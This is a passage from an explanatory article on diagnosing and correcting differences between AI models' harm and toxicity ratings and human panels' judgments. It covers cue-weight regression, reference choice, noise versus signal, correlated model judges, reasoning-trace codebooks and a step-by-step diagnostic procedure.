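1. **Ask for the cue.** In a separate conversation, have the model score the user's intent in each case, without rating harm. If its scores differ from the panel's, the two sides read the cases differently. If they match, the model can recognise intent when asked, but it may still overlook it when rating harm.
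2. **Edit the cue.** Change only the sentence that shows intent, and have the model rate both versions several times. If the ratings differ by more than they do between reruns, the model has registered the change. It is also worth making a veiled threat explicit. If the panel considers both versions equally hostile but the model's rating jumps, the model probably missed the veiled threat.
3. **State the cue's value.** Add the panel's intent score to every case, so that the model no longer has to infer it.
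4. **Re-estimate the weight.** Fit the regression again to the new ratings. If the weight rises to about 0.8, the model was failing to notice or use the cue. If it stays near 0.2, the difference lies in the model's beliefs or priorities.

To test for different beliefs, the developer can repeat the last two steps with the panel's estimate of how likely each user is to cause harm. The table shows the expected results if there is only one cause.

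| Cause of the low weight | Scores intent correctly when asked | Weight from the text alone | Weight with intent stated | Weight with intent and probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot recognise intent | No | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recognises intent only when asked | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Thinks hostile users rarely cause harm | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Considers intent less important | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

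Real results will often fall between these values, because a model may miss some threats and also discount the ones it notices.

Stating a value can also give it too much influence. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-written. Going from 20% to 80% would raise an ideal judge's log-odds for "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. Before post-training, the models' log-odds rose by only 6–51% of that amount. Afterwards, five of the six models overreacted, with increases 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount.

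The developer should therefore also try stating something irrelevant, such as the day of the week. If that also changes the ratings, some of the increase in the weight for intent may come from the emphasis. The human raters should see the same additions, because they may have missed some of the cues too.

Weller and Barkett's comparisons with a court and a bank included something like the third step, because the models received lists of cues instead of full case files. Overlooked details in long documents therefore can't explain why the models' weights differed from the institutions'. The models could still have misunderstood what a cue meant.

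## When should a systematic difference be corrected, and how?

A developer may find that a model identifies intent as accurately as a human panel does, predicts the same consequences, and still gives intent far more weight. The model and the panel then have different priorities, but their ratings don't show which should change. That depends on the reference, meaning the people, decisions or rules the model is supposed to follow.

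### Five possible references

An obvious reference for correction is the majority view of the system's users. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, for example about which comments are toxic, developers should train and test it on those users' judgments. But a majority can be unfair to a minority. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that surveys and weighted votes can't justify restricting fundamental rights, and that developers who consult people should also check whom they left out.

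Another option is to ask the people affected by the decisions, who may notice harms that others miss. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them, and cites evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But affected people can disagree with each other. A filter for abusive comments, for example, affects both the targets of abuse and the people whose comments it removes.

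An institution's past decisions may contain practical knowledge that nobody wrote down, and an institution that follows them treats new cases like old ones. But following them also preserves old mistakes, such as the weight the German bank gave to applicants' sex in its credit decisions.

Written rules are useful because people can read and challenge them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), for example, labellers had to rely only on a policy document and the evidence they were given, not on how AI agents usually behave. The researchers published a written justification for every disputed label they settled. Rules still leave room for interpretation, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that experts can disagree even when applying criminal law.

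Finally, an independent ethical or legal standard can apply even if it conflicts with the views of the users and the institution and with the institution's rules. *MedConstBench* (2026) scores answers to questions in medical ethics against twelve criteria, including avoiding assumptions based on race, sex or age. Standards like this usually rule out certain weights without specifying the rest.

The choice of reference can completely change how a model is judged. Suppose the steady model from the original example, which weights detail at 0.2 and intent at 0.8, also ignores whether the user writes in a minority dialect. The table compares it with five invented references, assuming that the three cues are uncorrelated and vary equally.

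| Reference | Detail | Intent | Dialect | Policy similarity (G) to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| People whom harmful replies have hurt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Past moderation decisions | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Written rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Anti-discrimination law | any | any | 0 | not applicable (model complies) |

The model's weights are badly calibrated to the majority but almost perfectly calibrated to the people whom harmful replies have hurt. Training the model to match the past decisions would make it break the law.

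The direction of a correction can also depend on the standard used. Even after Weller and Barkett told five models the bank's policy, the models on average gave less weight than the bank did to being a foreign worker. Matching the bank would mean raising that weight, while a standard that forbids using the attribute would require lowering it to zero.

### Can reasonable raters keep different weights?

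On a pluralist view, there may be no single correct set of weights. Two people can understand a case fully and still disagree about how much a hostile motive matters. To study such differences, Röttger and colleagues recommend *descriptive* annotation, in which annotators give their own opinions and researchers keep the whole range of answers. In *prescriptive* annotation, everyone applies one written policy, whatever they think of it. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes the choice between the two as a normative commitment that researchers should make explicit.

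The usual reply to pluralism is that a deployed system has to make a single decision in each case. A comment either stays up or comes down, and a kidney goes to one patient. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a social media company that needs a model to apply its content policy consistently.

They also tested how written guidance changes people's labels by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. So people can apply a shared policy fairly consistently if they have detailed guidelines.

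High agreement doesn't make the policy good, though. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose designers focused on getting coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

Pluralists can accept that a system needs a decision rule and still object to how developers choose it. In the panel divided between detail and intent, a reply rated 10 for detail and 0 for intent averages 5. A filter that blocks averages of 7 or higher lets it through, even though half the panel rated it 10. A filter that blocks any reply that at least a quarter of the panel rates 7 or higher stops it. Both filters apply one policy, but only the second takes account of the disagreement. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* similarly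 advises against averaging unresolved disagreements.

### Separating noise from signal in human disagreement

Before preserving human disagreement, a developer needs some evidence that it isn't just carelessness. Kraus and Kroll argue that the answer depends on the task, and they use an existing scale with three levels:

- *Manifest content* is visible on the surface, such as how often a name appears in a document. Disagreement is almost certainly a mistake.
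- *Latent pattern content* allows clear guidelines but includes some ambiguous cases, such as what a blurry image shows.
- *Latent projective content* requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, for example to identify sexist language. Much of the disagreement is then signal, and averaging it away loses information.

The scale helps with planning a study, but only repeated judgments can show how much of the disagreement in a particular dataset is noise.

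Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows the problem. A company was choosing between two filters to stop a chatbot from answering controversial questions. On 7,795 test questions, the filters agreed little more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.09). The stricter one flagged 988 questions that the other let through, while the reverse happened only 23 times. The researchers showed 50 of the 988 to 80 people who resembled the product's users and asked whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Most of the average ratings leaned towards yes, so the researchers recommended the stricter filter.

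Agreement among the 80 people was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the low agreement could reflect different opinions, noise or both. The survey also didn't ask whether the chatbot should refuse to answer, and someone could easily think that a question calls for a value judgment and still want an answer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to divide a model's errors between the task and the model. They have two extra people label the same items using the model's instructions, then compare everyone with the reference labels. If people make a certain type of error at rate h and the model makes it at rate m, their formula is

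errors due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

and the rest of m counts as the model's own error. With h at 20% and m at 30%, the task accounts for 12 percentage points and the model for 18.

The formula gives odd results. If the model and people both have a 20% error rate, the formula still attributes half of the model's errors to the model rather than the task. If the model's rate rises to 60%, the errors it attributes to the task rise from 10 to 15 percentage points, although the task hasn't changed. The model's share also mixes noise, misreading and different weights, which need different remedies. The formula is more useful as a rough warning that a task is ambiguous than as a measure of how ambiguous it is.

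### When models predict a group better than its members do

If the reference is a group's average opinion, the best judge of it may not belong to the group. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats people and models as estimators of that average. The study used 120 online comments that women, men and non-binary people had rated for toxicity. Other people and a range of language models then estimated what percentage of each group would call each comment toxic.

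The error of an average of k estimates has three parts:

mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Bias is the average error the estimators share. V is the variance of their individual errors around that bias, and γ is the correlation between those errors. With a bias of 0.1, a V of 0.04 and a γ of 0.25, a single estimate has an expected squared error of 0.05, and the average of four has 0.0275. Adding more estimates can't bring the expected squared error below 0.02, because the bias and the correlated errors remain.

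For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. The model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' opinions.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose 70% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman giving her own opinion can only answer yes or no, which amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0%, so her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that guesses 50% is off by 20 points, so its squared error is 0.04. Averaging about five women's answers would give an estimate about as accurate as the model's.

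But people who estimated percentages for their own group also did worse than the models, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Their estimates varied more, and they tended to underestimate how many people would find a comment toxic.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger advantage. The study compared models with 555 Americans who had rated the appropriateness of actions such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average rating than any participant's own ratings were, and three other models from 2025 beat at least 98% of participants. However, the models had to predict the average while the participants gave their own views, so someone with a sincere minority opinion counted as inaccurate.

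The advantage is less certain for small or narrowly defined groups. When Amin and colleagues narrowed the group from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women, the error rose for all 16 models they tested. But several models improved when the group narrowed from Generation Z to less-educated Generation Z men. These comparisons included no human estimates, so they don't show that people would have done better. A narrower group also has fewer raters, so noise in the reference may explain part of the increase.

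The evidence of a human advantage is better for predicting how groups differ. The researchers compared the estimated gap between men and non-binary people on each comment with the actual gap. The correlation was 0.31 for people who estimated their own group's views, but only 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the reasoning models. GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning did about as well as people. The best models and people didn't differ significantly in predicting the gap between women and men. A model can therefore predict each group's average well but still miss which comments divide the groups.

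Reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse because the models switched to a different standard. Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target of a comment that called men trash, and predicted that 42% of them would call it toxic, when the actual figure was 89%. The model had started applying its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say.

There are reasons to ask people besides accuracy. Amin and colleagues accept that the people affected by a high-stakes decision may have a claim to take part in it, even if a model could predict their average answer.

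### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging repeated runs is a cheap remedy, but it works only on noise. Suppose a model rates harm 0.8 points too high on average, and its ratings of the same reply have a standard deviation of 0.6. The average of n independent runs has an expected squared error of

bias² + variance / n = 0.8² + 0.6² / n

| Independent runs | Bias² | Remaining noise | Total error |
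|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.004 | 0.644 |

Nine runs remove most of the noise, but no number of runs can bring the error below 0.64. Removing the bias would lower the error to 0.36 with a single run. Subtracting 0.8 from every rating would remove the bias if it comes from a difference in severity, but not if it comes from different weights.

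Averaging may also help less with models that have had the usual post-training. Amin and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 3 12B and found that the post-trained one had about a thirtieth of the other's variance, but an average bias of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 for the other.

### Why a panel of models can share a mistake

Averaging the ratings of several models helps if their biases point in different directions. Strimling and colleagues give examples of both outcomes, using a scale from 0 to 9. For writing at a job interview, three models' ratings were about 2.4 to 3.1 points too high and Claude Sonnet 4's was 3.7 points too low, so the average was off by only 1.1. For mumbling at the cinema, all four ratings were 2.1 to 3.0 points too low, and the average was still 2.6 too low. Across all 555 scenarios, the models' errors correlated with each other at 0.29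 to 0.60.

A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a ρ of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93% on one set of paired answers. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

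*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

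Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Either way, adding similar models wouldn't bring the panel much closer to the human majority.

A more diverse panel can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. They recommend testing the judges on a small set of cases with trusted labels before deciding how to combine them. The same cases can reveal a shared bias if the labels come from the reference the developer has chosen.

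### Reasoning traces and better codebooks

If a model's weights do need to change, a developer can tell it the target weights or fine-tune it on examples, with the mixed results described earlier. Another possibility is to give it the reasoning behind the human ratings. Most datasets contain only the ratings, so Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct the reasoning:

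1. A reasoning model rates each item 16 times and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. The researchers keep the first attempt whose final rating matches the human one, and discard the rest.
3. They use the surviving traces to fine-tune a small model, or to write a more detailed codebook (the instructions and scoring guide) for models they can't train.

They tested this on stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put the cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Fine-tuning a small model on the traces raised its average tau from 0.197 to 0.281, while fine-tuning it on the ratings alone gave 0.191, so the traces helped.

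They tested the new codebooks on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows the average over all tasks, followed by two cases where the measures moved in opposite directions. Reliability here means how closely the four models agreed with each other.

| | Agreement with people, before and after | Reliability across models, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, codebook from DeepSeek-R1 traces | 0.316 → 0.361 | 0.580 → 0.621 |
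| Story engagement, codebook from DeepSeek-R1 traces | 0.303 → 0.380 | 0.883 → 0.810 |
| Story complexity, codebook from gpt-oss-120b traces | 0.428 → 0.401 | 0.613 → 0.771 |

On average, the codebooks improved the models' agreement with people and with each other. On story engagement, however, the models agreed more with people but less with each other, perhaps because the original codebook had encouraged a shared bias. On story complexity, one codebook made the models agree much more with each other and slightly less with people.

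The study didn't measure whether each model became more consistent with itself. For some datasets, the researchers also removed items on which human ratings varied widely, so the results show little about cases where people have different values. A trace that ends in the right rating may be a useful teaching example, but it doesn't necessarily show how the human rater thought.

### A diagnostic procedure

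The methods in the earlier sections work best in a particular order, because each step rules out an explanation that could distort the next step. Suppose a model's harm ratings correlate at only 0.40 with a human panel's average.

1. Repeat the judgments. The panel rates some of the replies again on another day, and the model rates them again in fresh conversations. The panel's two sets of averages correlate at 0.80, and the model's two sets of ratings at 0.99.
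2. Randomise the order and wording. The developer shuffles anything that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the scoring criteria, and uses several equivalent versions of the instructions. The model's reliability falls to 0.90, so the 0.99 had concealed some sensitivity to format.
3. Estimate the weights, on replies where detail and intent vary independently. The panel's are 0.8 and 0.2, and the model's are 0.2 and 0.8, so G is 0.47. The developer also compares the average ratings, to check for severity.
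4. Compute the agreement ceiling. It is √(0.80 × 0.90), or 0.85, so the corrected correlation is 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47. This matches G, which suggests that the different weights account for nearly all the disagreement that noise doesn't explain. A corrected correlation well below G would suggest that at least one side was reacting consistently to something the regression had missed.
5. Check the reading of the cues. The developer runs the tests for misreading and different beliefs from the previous section. If the weights stay the same throughout, the model and the panel probably have different priorities.
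6. Choose the reference, and compare both the model and the panel with it.

The developer chooses the reference last because the first five steps describe how the two sides differ without assuming that either is right. The developer should still write down the reasons for that choice before looking at the results. Otherwise, they would be tempted to choose whichever reference the model already matches.

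| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ratings change on identical reruns | Noise in the model | Average independent runs |
| Ratings are stable on reruns but change with order or wording | Sensitivity to format | Average over orders and equivalent wordings |
| Corrected correlation is near 1, with similar weights and averages | Mostly noise, often in the human ratings | Collect more ratings and leave the model's weights alone |
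| Corrected correlation is near 1, but the averages differ | Severity | Shift the scores or move the cutoff |
| Weights differ until the prompt states the cue's value | Misreading or overlooking the cue | Teach the model to recognise the cue, or supply its value |
| Weights differ until the prompt states the risk of harm | Different beliefs | Find out who is right, then supply the evidence |
| Weights differ whatever the prompt states | Different priorities | Change the weights of whichever side departs from the reference |
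| Weights match, but the corrected correlation is low | An unrecorded cue or a non-linear policy | Examine the residuals and add cues or interactions |
| Panel members are each consistent but disagree with each other | Different policies within the panel | Choose a decision rule openly instead of averaging by default |
| Several models agree with each other but not with the reference | A shared bias | Correct it using trusted labels, not more models |

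A difference may have several causes at once, so the developer should repeat the tests on new cases after each change. The developer should stop once agreement reaches the ceiling. Xu and colleagues warn that pushing agreement higher risks teaching the model the noise and personal biases in the human labels.
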